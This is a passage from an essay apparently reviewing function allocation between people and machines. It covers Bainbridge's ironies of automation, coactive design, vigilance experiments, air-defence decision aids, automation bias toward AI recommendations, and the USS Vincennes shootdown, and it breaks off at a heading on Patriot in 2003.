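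Bainbridge's main examples come from process plants, such as chemical works. If the automatic controller fails, the operator has to take over. An experienced operator can move the plant to a new output level smoothly, with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so someone who has watched the controller for years may have become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its behavior. An operator who has to act at once has no such chance, and probably faces an unusual fault that calls for more skill than normal.

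Watching the controller is no easier. Making operators write down readings is a traditional way to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time. At best the operator can judge whether a decision looks acceptable, yet the designers presumably installed the computer because they did not think human judgment was good enough.

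Bainbridge also found fault with an entry in some later versions of the Fitts list, which credited people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance gets worse gradually instead of collapsing. She thought this would be a bad quality in a machine that people have to monitor, because a slow decline is hard to notice, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Whether a quality is a strength therefore depends on who else is involved in the work, and scoring people and machines separately leaves this out.

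Bainbridge proposed mostly practical remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, practise on a simulator. The Navy's later experiments with ten-minute periods of manual control gave some support to the first idea, at least for monitoring. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely practise on real faults.

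The paper is short and argues mainly from other people's findings. Its evidence on manual skill compares experienced operators with inexperienced ones, not the same operators before and after automation. The conclusion that operators lose their skill after automation is plausible, but Bainbridge gave no measure of how much they lose or how quickly. She didn't reject allocation, but she reported the view of several engineers that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was "no longer sufficient", since it ignored how the two would work together and how the operator would stay skilled and motivated.

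### The pair as the unit of analysis

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a larger change in the same year. Their *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999) defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that plans and modifies its actions using knowledge about itself and its environment. Their fuller definition, quoted in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’* (2017), adds that such a system pursues goals and can view a problem in more than one way. By this definition, people are obviously cognitive systems and machines could become cognitive systems. A person and a machine working together are definitely a cognitive system when "regarded as a whole".

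A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines treated as one unit of analysis. Designers judge it by how well it keeps control of its task. At the radar station, the unit would be the operators, the computer and the displays between them. The station's task is to keep track of what is in the sky, and a designer would ask how well it does this when traffic is heavy or part of the equipment fails.

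This resembles Jordan's complementarity, except that Jordan held that people and machines differ in kind, while Hollnagel and Woods apply one definition to both. The reason, according to Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, is that a designer will probably have to use the same language for the machine as for the person. Engineers had described the operator as a servo. Hollnagel and Woods instead described the machine in human terms, as having an "image" of its operator, which consists of the assumptions about the operator that its designer has built in. If those assumptions are wrong, the machine will not suit its actual operator.

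The definition provides no measure of success. Any arrangement that includes a person can meet it, even one in which a bored operator approves whatever the computer suggests. Woods offered a stricter standard in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), under which the person and machine together should do better than either could alone.

Woods thought that many computer advisers of the time would fail this test. He imagined an expert system that asks the user for data and then presents a diagnosis. The user has to type in the data and catch any bad answers. Officially the user is responsible for the decision, but can only accept or reject what the computer offers, and may end up always doing one or the other. Woods also quoted a complaint about programs for laying out electronic circuits. Such a program does almost the whole job but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer does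 not know why the program put anything where it did, and so has to rethink the entire problem.

A person and a machine together can even do worse than the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled a common arrangement in which an automatic detector raises alarms and a person checks them. In their model, how well the pair performs depends heavily on how readily the detector raises an alarm and how busy the person is.

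Suppose a radar station receives 1,000 echoes in a night, of which 20 are aircraft, and its operator has time to examine 50 alarms.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that raise an alarm | 19 | 16 |
| Birds and waves that raise an alarm | 98 | 20 |
| Alarms in total | 117 | 36 |
| Alarms the operator examines | 50 | 36 |
| Aircraft found | about 8 | 16 |

The sensitive detector catches more aircraft, but the operator picks alarms at random and reaches fewer than half of them. An engineer who judged the detector by how many aircraft it caught would choose the sensitive setting, which makes the station perform worse.

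### The argument against "who does what"

Nearly twenty years later, Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, used this way of thinking to attack function allocation itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Allocation by list assumes that people and machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses.
2. It also assumes that a machine can replace a person in one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged.
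3. In fact, automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it.
4. Using a machine's strength therefore does not simply remove a human weakness. It creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody expected.
5. So the question of who does what cannot lead to progress, however carefully designers refine their lists.
6. Designers should ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

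Critics call the second premise the substitution myth, a name that Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings introduced in 1997. Hollnagel and Dekker explain that substitution works only when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. A mechanic can replace a bolt with an identical one, but the functions in a control room interact constantly, so replacing whoever performs one of them will usually affect the others.

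They cite a study by Richard Cook and Woods of how operating theatre staff adapted to a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The system was meant to take over the display of blood pressure and other readings, but staff could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on its standard screens, so they rearranged the display before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, set the sensors to zero and chose which readings would appear in a particular window. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although the machine showed it only after somebody had set it up. A list of functions drawn up before the machine arrived would not have included this work.

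Hollnagel and Dekker also use the theory of automata to explain how a machine can limit the person beside it. A simple automaton has a set of internal states, a set of inputs it can recognise and a set of possible outputs. Two rules determine everything it does:

next state = λ(current state, input)

output = δ(current state, input)

The rules work only for inputs that the designer has listed. Anything else has no effect, sends the machine to some default state or makes it malfunction. Suppose the computer at the radar station accepts only "friendly", "hostile" or "unknown" for each track. An operator with a grease pencil could once write on the plotting board that an echo was probably two aircraft flying close together. At the computer, the operator can still make that judgment but has to choose one of the three labels, so the commander never hears about the probable second aircraft.

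These examples support the premises about how automation changes work, but they don't show how often the changes are large enough to matter. Dekker and Woods's case that designers should give up allocation altogether depends on the changes being large.

### Two functions and four allocations

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. The radar station has to detect each aircraft and then identify it. The computer detects 90% of aircraft, and a person detects 85%. The computer correctly identifies 80% of detected aircraft, whether it or a person detected them. A person correctly identifies 90% of the aircraft they have tracked since detecting them, but only 75% of those they receive from the computer as symbols, because they have not seen how those aircraft moved.

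Designers who follow the comparison rule measure people on the existing system, where they do both jobs, and get 0.85 and 0.90. The computer wins at detection and the person wins at identification. The designers expect to identify 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of all aircraft. What they get is different:

| Who detects | Who identifies | Aircraft detected and correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 |
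| Computer | Computer | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 |
| Person | Computer | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 |
| Computer | Person | 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 |

The rule produces the worst of the four arrangements. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the station identifies 675, compared with the expected 810 and the 765 it identified before automation. This arrangement also fails Woods's test, since either the computer or the person would do better alone.

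The rule fails even with more careful measurement. Suppose the designers realise that the operator will be working from symbols, and use 0.75 as the human score for identification. The rule now assigns both functions to the computer, and the station identifies 0.72 of aircraft. That is better than 0.675 but still worse than leaving both jobs to the person. The rule fails because it allocates each function separately, when having a person detect aircraft also helps that person identify them.

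The size of the interaction matters, though. The list's choice would still be the best of the four if people working from symbols were right more than 85% of the time (0.765 ÷ 0.90 = 0.85). If losing sight of the track reduced the operator's accuracy by only three percentage points, the designers' forecast would be slightly too high, but their choice would still be correct. Dekker and Woods are right that a list cannot reveal such effects, but a designer has to find out in each case whether they change the answer.

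The example also shows the benefit of better coordination. Suppose the computer still detects the aircraft, but its display now includes each one's recent path and speed. If this raises the operator's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.88, the station identifies 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 of aircraft. With only the display changed, the allocation that ranked last of the original four now does better than any of them did. This is the strongest argument for asking how people and machines work together, because the answer can change which allocation is best.

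### Replies from the defenders of allocation

De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 report foresaw most of these effects, such as loss of skill and poor takeovers from automatic equipment, and has received no credit for it. They are right about the report, and their reply has some force against Hollnagel and Dekker, who say that Fitts proposed "a rigorous method to compare humans and machines", when the report offered only a starting point. But the handbooks passed on the eleven statements, which contain none of these warnings. The report's authors felt a need to add the warnings, which tends to support the view that a list is not enough.

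De Winter and Dodou also defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain which functions people have already automated, rather than to guide engineers. The objection does not apply to this reading, because a theory that designers will automate what machines do better can be true even if the result often disappoints the designers. However, this defence abandons the list as a guide for engineers, which is how Price, the handbooks and the military standards used it and what Dekker and Woods were attacking.

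The psychologist Gavan Lintern raised a more practical difficulty. He argued that if human factors specialists lose interest in who does what, engineers will not take them seriously, because engineers cannot build anything until somebody has decided what it will do. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) likewise argues that allocation should remain an explicit stage early in design. It recommends that the people who commission and use a system take part, that the decisions rest on evidence, and that everyone discuss them in terms of risk. If nobody allocates functions openly, a programmer is likely to do so by accident.

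The radar example also supports Lintern. It shows that separate scores can mislead, but the designer still decides who does what, by scoring four complete arrangements and choosing one. The substitution argument rules out only the assumption that a function's score stays the same when other functions are reassigned. Dekker and Woods's fifth premise, that the whole question is useless, goes further than the earlier premises can support.

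They could reply that nobody knows the figure of 0.75 until the new station is running. This is a serious problem, because allocation methods already lacked data on human performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning quote Price's 1985 remark that such data would have to be "calibrated to the specific conditions of a new design". Scoring whole arrangements needs even more data than scoring functions does. Prototypes and simulators can supply some of it, but only about effects that somebody thought to look for, whereas the staff in the operating theatre discovered their extra work by using the machine.

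### Coactive design

Telling designers to make machines good team players gives them little guidance. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) made interdependence between people and robots the central idea of an approach called coactive design. Most of the 2011 paper's authors worked at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida or at Delft University of Technology. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned the approach into a method that engineers could follow.

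Coactive design starts from an old observation by the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon that designers who treat work purely as assigning tasks overlook the problem of coordination. It makes coordination the main subject. Two parties are interdependent when they rely on each other in a joint activity, either because one lacks something it needs or because help would make the work go better. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. A warning to watch one's step is optional, but good teams give many such warnings.

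Help also creates new needs. A blind person with a guide dog no longer has to see the way, but now has to tell the dog where to go, a need that lasts only as long as the dog is necessary. Johnson and his colleagues want designers to follow these consequences step by step and look for them again after every change to the design, which they describe as applying the lesson of the substitution myth.

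Each relationship that the designers decide to support leads to up to three requirements:

- **Observability.** Each party can see what it needs to know about the other's condition, and about the other's knowledge of the task and surroundings.
- **Predictability.** Each acts predictably enough for the other to rely on this when planning.
- **Directability.** Each can influence what the other does, through anything from a direct order to a hint.

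An operator can have too much information as well as too little, so the designer aims to provide just enough to support the chosen relationships.

To find the requirements, the designer fills in an interdependence table. Its rows are the parts of the task, with the capacities that each one needs, such as sensing something or deciding what it is. For every row the designer considers who could do the work and who could help, and gives each a colour:

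| Colour | Whoever does the work | Whoever helps |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do some of it, but not enough | Must help for it to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Johnson and his colleagues illustrate this with a robot from earlier work by Terrence Fong. The robot can drive around obstacles by itself, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could drive straight through something. A person looking at a picture can often tell. One row of the table, with the requirements that follow from it, looks like this:

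| Capacity needed | Robot does the work | Person helps | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an obstacle is passable | Yellow | Yellow | The person can see the obstacle (observability). The robot reliably asks before going on (predictability). The answer changes what the robot does (directability). |

Fong's solution was a handheld computer that displayed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the person did not reply in time, the robot decided for itself. This let either of them make the judgment, whereas the comparison rule would probably have given it to the person, which would stop the robot whenever the person was busy. Johnson and his colleagues later drew up their table to show how a designer could work out what has to pass between person and robot.

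But the method still relies on comparison. Its colours score how well each party can perform each part of the task, on a four-step scale, and somebody has to assign them. A designer who gives the robot a yellow needs much the same information as Price's panel needed to place a point on its diagram. The real improvements are that the table includes helpers as well as performers, and that designers are supposed to revise the colours as the system changes. Once the computer takes over tracking at the radar station, somebody has to notice that the operator's green for identification should now be yellow, and change it.

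### Five requirements for an allocation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett took a less radical position in *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (2014), a review of the literature. They kept the idea of allocation and set out five conditions for a good one:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all of its functions together.
3. The team can make the allocation work with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
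4. The allocation suits the way the work changes over time.
5. The allocation is the result of deliberate design decisions.

A list helps only with the first condition. Coactive design mostly addresses the third by specifying what reasonable teamwork requires. The second covers something an interdependence table can easily miss because it goes through the work row by row. For example, an operator may have time to answer one robot's question about an obstacle but not questions from six robots at once. The fifth condition is a direct answer to the proposal to stop asking who does what.

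Feigh and Pritchett's conditions are more useful for rejecting allocations than for ranking them. All four arrangements in the radar example might meet the conditions, since a person who identifies 75 percent of aircraft correctly can perform the function, if imperfectly. A designer would still have to measure the whole station to find that one arrangement identifies 90 more aircraft in every 1,000 than another.

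### A contest between robot teams

The main published test of coactive design is a competition that its inventors entered. In June 2013 DARPA held the Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot's tasks were to walk over mud, hills and debris, to drive a car along a road, and to attach a hose to a spigot and open a valve. Each team attempted five versions of each task and had 30 minutes per attempt. Every signal was delayed by at least half a second, and DARPA limited how much data teams could send, partly to encourage them to make the robot autonomous.

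Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. The IHMC team, which used coactive design, built its system around a human operator and accepted that it would lose some credit for sending more data. It came first with 52 points, and the next three teams had 39, 34 and 30. The penalty was small, as IHMC still scored better on saving data than five of the other eight ranked teams.

The hose task shows how the method affected the design. The team first tried to automate the grasp completely by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not reliably put its hand in the right place or tell whether it had hold of the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then played the sequence back one step at a time and showed the operator each movement in advance. But when a step went wrong, the operator could only give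 up and make a new recording. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

In the five hose runs the team used 50 of these recorded sequences, half of which ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99 per cent of the arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, and the other 1 per cent by moving individual joints directly. Johnson and colleagues report that the team would have failed three of the five runs without the direct joint control, which a designer might well have removed because it was so rarely used.

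That figure is probably the most useful evidence from the contest, because it compares success with likely failure on the same task. The ranking is weaker evidence, because coactive design was only one of many differences between the teams, which also had different programmers, operators and walking software. IHMC had worked hard on reliable walking, since a half-second delay meant that nobody could help the robot keep its balance. Johnson and his colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. The institute later came second in the 2015 finals, which used real robots, but that result has the same limitation. Separating the effect of the method from the skill of its inventors would require several teams of similar ability to design for the same robot, with only some using interdependence tables.

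## Experiments on simulated weapon tasks

The robot contest compared whole systems that differed in dozens of ways. Laboratory experiments are much less realistic, but they let the experimenter change one thing at a time. Much of the experimental evidence on allocation comes from people doing simplified military tasks, such as searching a radar screen, running an air-defence station or choosing a target.

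### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth at Cambridge to study the problem, and he set out to find how long a watch should last.

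Mackworth's laboratory substitute for the radar screen was a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white dial, one step every second, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Twelve times in 20 minutes the pointer skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. These signals made up 1 per cent of about 1,200 movements.

People became worse at this quite soon. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Mackworth also tried several variations:

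- A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely.
- Some people had to listen for a telephone message during the two hours. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but when it came, after an hour, and urged them to try harder, they improved sharply.
- Others had a second display showing an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenter had told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

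These results gave the RAF a fairly good answer to its question, since they supported watches of about half an hour with rests in between. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues cited Mackworth for the much broader claim that people make poor monitors. That claim depends on why people miss signals and whether they also miss them on equipment that looks less like a clock.

### Failing to see and failing to report

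A watcher who misses a signal may not have noticed it, or may have noticed something and decided that it was not worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. Let H be the proportion of signals that the watcher reports and F the proportion of ordinary events that the watcher wrongly reports as signals. The watcher's sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The other quantity is the criterion, which is how sure the watcher has to be before reporting anything.

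Suppose a watcher on the clock test reports 85 per cent of the skips in the first half hour and gives false alarms on 1 per cent of the ordinary movements. d′ is 1.04 + 2.33, or about 3.4. If the watcher later reports only 75 per cent of the skips and false alarms drop to 0.36 per cent, d′ is 0.67 + 2.69, still about 3.4. The watcher sees as well as before but has become more cautious. With about 1,800 movements in half an hour, the only sign of this caution is a drop in false alarms from about 18 to about six. Many watchkeeping experiments produce so few false alarms that nobody could detect such a change.

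The Cambridge psychologist Donald Broadbent explained this approach at a 1961 symposium funded by the US Office of Naval Research. Two years later he and Margaret Gregory reported that time on watch made people more cautious without reducing their sensitivity. That same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using versions of the clock, found that sensitivity did fall. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports Broadbent's finding and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, treats the question as still open. It adds a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from the other two.

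The right remedy depends on why detections declined. If the observers over the Bay of Biscay had grown too cautious, their officers could have told them to report doubtful blips and had somebody else check them. If they had stopped looking, they needed shorter watches or a machine to do the watching. The decline alone does not show which remedy was needed, and only the machine would have replaced the human observer.

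### Screens that keep the signal

Some critics doubted that the clock test represented military watchkeeping. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) cites Elliott, who reported that performance in close simulations of radar and asdic (sonar) searches never showed the rapid early decline seen in the clock test. Performance occasionally declined slowly during a two-hour watch, but more often it didn't change.

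They also describe two groups of experiments with conflicting results. Adams and colleagues at the University of Illinois simulated a semi-automatic radar with 6 or 36 symbols on the screen. People hardly ever missed a signal, and after three hours they took only about a second longer to notice one. Howell, Johnston and Goldstein used up to 32 symbols, and in their hardest condition the average delay grew from 8 seconds to 22.

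Thackray and colleagues tried to settle the question for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning highly automated air traffic control. Forty-eight male students each spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen that showed 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. Twenty times an hour, the altitude beside one aircraft changed to 999, which represented a malfunction that the computer had not detected.

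| Aircraft on the screen | Average time to notice | Change over two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 seconds | No reliable change |
| 8 | 3.7 seconds | No reliable change |
| 16 | 7.6 seconds | Became slower |

With 16 aircraft, the slowest responses became slower while the fastest stayed about the same, which suggests occasional lapses of attention rather than a general slowing. The students still missed only one of 1,920 signals.

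The clock's skip was over in a moment, so a person whose attention lapsed for ten seconds would miss it. The same lapse would only delay the response to the 999, which stayed on the screen for up to a minute. Designers can therefore keep a person on watch and remove much of the danger by having the equipment hold a signal until somebody responds. This works only for signals that the equipment can recognise. The wartime radar could not hold a submarine's blip on the screen because it could not distinguish a submarine from a wave.

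### RAND's air-defence crews

In the early 1950s psychologists at RAND studied people who had more freedom than Mackworth's subjects, who could only try harder at their task. John Kennedy, a RAND consultant, had suggested the work in August 1950. By the autumn of 1951 the Systems Research Laboratory had premises in Santa Monica and a staff that included the psychologists Kennedy, William Biel and Robert Chapman and the mathematician Allen Newell.

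*The Story of SDD* (Marzocco, 1956), an internal RAND history, describes a fairly complete model of the air-defence direction centre at Tacoma, Washington, built with partial models of three early-warning stations. IBM machines computed the movements of imaginary aircraft, which appeared on mock radar screens. *Description of the Air-Defense Experiments II* (Newell, 1955) discusses how hard it is to make such an environment suit the crew's task while keeping enough control to collect useful data.

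The laboratory ran four experiments, each with a code name:

| Experiment | Date | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| Casey | February to June 1952 | 28 college students |
| Cowboy | January and February 1953 | Air Force crew |
| Cobra | February 1954 | Air Force crew |
| Cogwheel | June 1954 | Officers of the 27th Air Division |

RAND did the research, and the Air Force supplied the military crews after hearing how well the students had done. In the Cowboy experiment, the crew worked eight hours a day for about five weeks while the experimenters raised the difficulty of the air traffic in steps. Marzocco wrote that by the end the crew was coping with problems it could not have handled without the training.

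In *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments* (1959), Chapman, Kennedy, Newell and Biel looked back on the work. They concluded that a complex system performs as its owners want only if it is designed and managed for flexibility, and that the way to get flexibility is to use people's ability to learn. They compared a crew to an organism that adapts to its surroundings, and wanted managers to create the conditions in which crews would find better uses for their resources.

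A human limit can depend on working methods that the crew is able to change, which is a problem for any fixed list of such limits. Suppose an operator can pass on ten position reports a minute. If every aircraft must be reported once a minute, the operator can handle ten aircraft, and a designer measuring the job would record ten as the human limit. If the crew then decides to report ordinary airliners only once every five minutes, while still reporting four suspicious aircraft every minute, the operator has six reports a minute left, enough for 30 airliners. The operator now handles 34 aircraft without speaking any faster.

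Ten reports a minute is still a limit, as a defender of lists could point out. But to decide who will track the aircraft, the designer needs to know how many aircraft the crew can handle, and cannot know this until a crew has practised.

The experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the laboratory taught its crews as well as observing them. Marzocco's statement about what would have been impossible is a judgment. To test it, the laboratory would have had to give an untrained crew the hardest traffic from the start. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a historian's study of the project, stresses that the psychologists constantly had to intervene in the system they were observing. They came away with experience of simulating air defence but "little theoretical understanding" of how best to organise people and machines. The experiments show that crews can adapt a great deal, but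 they do not establish which functions a crew should have.

The experiments led the Air Force to give RAND a $1.2 million contract in August 1953 to turn the laboratory's methods into a training programme for real radar stations. Fitts had argued for redesigning equipment instead, but the services were again paying for training. They were also buying SAGE, the computerised air-defence system. Marzocco wrote that replacing manual air defence with SAGE increased the number of people needed and required greater skill from them. A SAGE direction centre had an operations crew of more than a hundred.

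### Aids that inform and aids that advise

By the 1980s computers could assess aircraft as well as display their tracks, and the Army was paying for experiments on how to use them. For example, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) studied the division of air-defence work between an operator and a computer in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, written for the Army Research Institute. If such a computer is sometimes wrong, a designer has to decide whether it should identify an aircraft for the operator or recommend a response.

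William Crocoll and Bruce Coury tested this in *Status or Recommendation* (1990). People had to identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. Some received status information (the computer's identification of the aircraft), some received a recommendation about engaging it, and others received both. When the computer was right, the kinds of aid were about equally useful. When it was wrong, people given only status information did better than those given recommendations.

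Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman ran a more detailed comparison in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people chose enemy units on a map and matched them with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the information they needed. Three others also helped with the decision to different degrees, and the most advanced recommended a single choice. The aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. The experimenters measured the speed and accuracy of decisions, performance on a second task, and people's ratings of workload, trust and confidence.

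People were faster with a correct aid than with no aid. When aids that were right 80 per cent of the time made an error, all three decision aids reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. With aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, wrong information and wrong decisions both reduced accuracy. The information aid therefore had an advantage only when the automation was fairly reliable.

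Both experiments support automating information more fully than decisions, probably because an operator who is told to fire can do so without weighing the decision. If the system reports only that an aircraft is probably hostile, the operator still has to decide whether to fire, and may notice while deciding that it is flying along an airliner's route.

A smaller loss when the aid is wrong does not make an aid better overall, however. Suppose a recommendation raises accuracy by g over plain information when it is right, and lowers it by L when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a proportion p of cases, recommendations give more correct decisions when

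p × g > (1 − p) × L

If a correct recommendation gains 5 percentage points and a wrong one loses 20, the expected gain and loss are equal at p = 0.8, and any more reliable aid should give recommendations. Crocoll and Coury's result counts against recommendations because they found a loss without a matching gain. A designer could still reasonably choose recommendations if the aid is right 99 times in 100, operators are short of time, and the one mistake is not catastrophic.

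Information and decision were also hard to separate in the identification task. If the rule is to fire at hostile aircraft, a computer that labels an aircraft "hostile" has nearly made the decision. Rovira and her colleagues were more careful in their practical advice, which was that designers who cannot guarantee a fully reliable decision aid should give people information support or some other way to inspect the raw data. That advice seems to be the part worth keeping, because a label alone would leave operators in the same position as the Patriot crew.

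### What the simulations leave out

In these experiments the events of interest were common. Mackworth's pointer skipped every couple of minutes, and the better aids in the 2007 study were wrong one time in five. Experimenters have little choice about this, because rare events take too long to observe. At ten seconds per decision, a person would see 20 wrong recommendations in about 17 minutes if one in five were wrong, but in about 56 hours if one in a thousand were wrong.

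This probably biases the results in the operator's favour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals, and do so faster, when signals are frequent, and that people who practised with frequent signals continue to do better afterwards. Rovira and her colleagues found that wrong decisions from the more reliable aids did more damage than wrong information, but there was no such clear difference with the less reliable aids. An operator whose equipment has been right for years may be less prepared for its mistakes than a student in a laboratory experiment.

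Training probably reduces the decline in performance over a session. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, several hundred practice trials made a detection task automatic, so that people could do it quickly and with little effort, and their performance then held steady for the whole session. Laboratory studies of beginners may therefore exaggerate how fast a trained observer declines. Of the experiments described here, only RAND's had military crews working together for weeks, but they also had the weakest controls. Crew members could cover for one another and revise their procedures, which a person watching a clock alone cannot do.

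The effect of real danger is harder to predict. It might make operators more careful about a computer's advice, or leave them no time to check it. The patrols over the Bay of Biscay at least show that high stakes alone do not keep people alert. The observers knew what a missed submarine could do and still missed more submarines as the hours passed.

### Recommendations from artificial agents

Researchers have recently returned to identification tasks, using aids that they present as artificial intelligence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a study funded by the US Air Force's research office, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people decide from briefly shown aerial images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave its opinion, and the person could reconsider before choosing whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but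 people reversed their judgment in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help described as coming from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The same recommendation can therefore help one operator and mislead another, a difference that an average over all participants would hide.

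Both studies are consistent with the older finding that a wrong recommendation pulls people away from a correct answer. They cannot show whether information alone would do less harm, because the aids gave opinions and neither study was designed to compare an opinion with a display of evidence. The experimenters also wrote the advice themselves instead of taking it from a working AI system. A modern system's mistakes are not random and may occur on the same images that people find difficult. If so, showing the operator the raw image would help less than it did in 2007.

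## Weapon-system accidents and crew cuts as evidence

Accidents involve trained crews, real danger and unplanned events, which laboratory experiments mostly lack, so writers on function allocation have often used them as evidence. They have also cited ships that the US Navy sent to sea with unusually small crews. It is hard to say what these cases prove about how to divide tasks between people and machines.

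### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving at the ship. The plane did not answer their radio warnings, and seven minutes after take-off they shot it down, killing about 290 people.

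The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded what its sensors measured. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared these recordings with the ship's report of the same day:

| | Aegis recordings | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Nearly 13,000 feet at launch, and climbing throughout | 7,800 feet and descending |
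| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A code of a kind that any aircraft can send | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |

The military code may well have come from another aircraft. When an operator selected the airliner on his console, the symbol followed it towards the ship, but the range setting of the identification equipment stayed near the airfield until he moved it by hand. He left it there for almost 90 seconds, during which a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft automatically, which would be a much smaller change of allocation than most writers have had in mind.

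Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. The large screens in front of the captain could not show current altitude. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, visited a mock-up of the system and asked for more human engineering of its displays.

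This reading is right only if a better display would have changed what the crew did. That is plausible for the captain, who had his screen set to show the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. It is less clear for the operator who kept calling out a falling altitude, because his console showed a rising one. An upward arrow might have been harder to misread than a changing number, but the inquiry did not test this.

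A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that stress led the operator, once convinced that he was watching an F-14, to unconsciously make the evidence fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". This explanation assumes that he would have read the same console correctly when calm. The inquiry also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which he called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners took it for the altitude. In that case, a rule about how to phrase reports could be enough to prevent the mistake.

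The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. This comparison does not isolate the effect of stress, because Sides was not fighting the gunboats and the airliner was also not heading for it. Its captain therefore had less reason to worry, however calm he was.

Other readers take the case to show the limits of leaving judgment to people. The inquiry partly supports this reading, because it concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The system recorded that the aircraft was climbing but did not identify it as an airliner. A computer programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have fired too. A rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have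 prevented this, but an enemy could have learned to attack while climbing. The correct altitude data therefore support having the machine report altitude directly to the captain, but not having it decide whether to fire.

The altitude may not even have mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably didn't settle the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. If Crowe was right, the captain would have faced much the same decision even with a perfect altitude display and a perfectly calm operator.

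### Patriot in 2003

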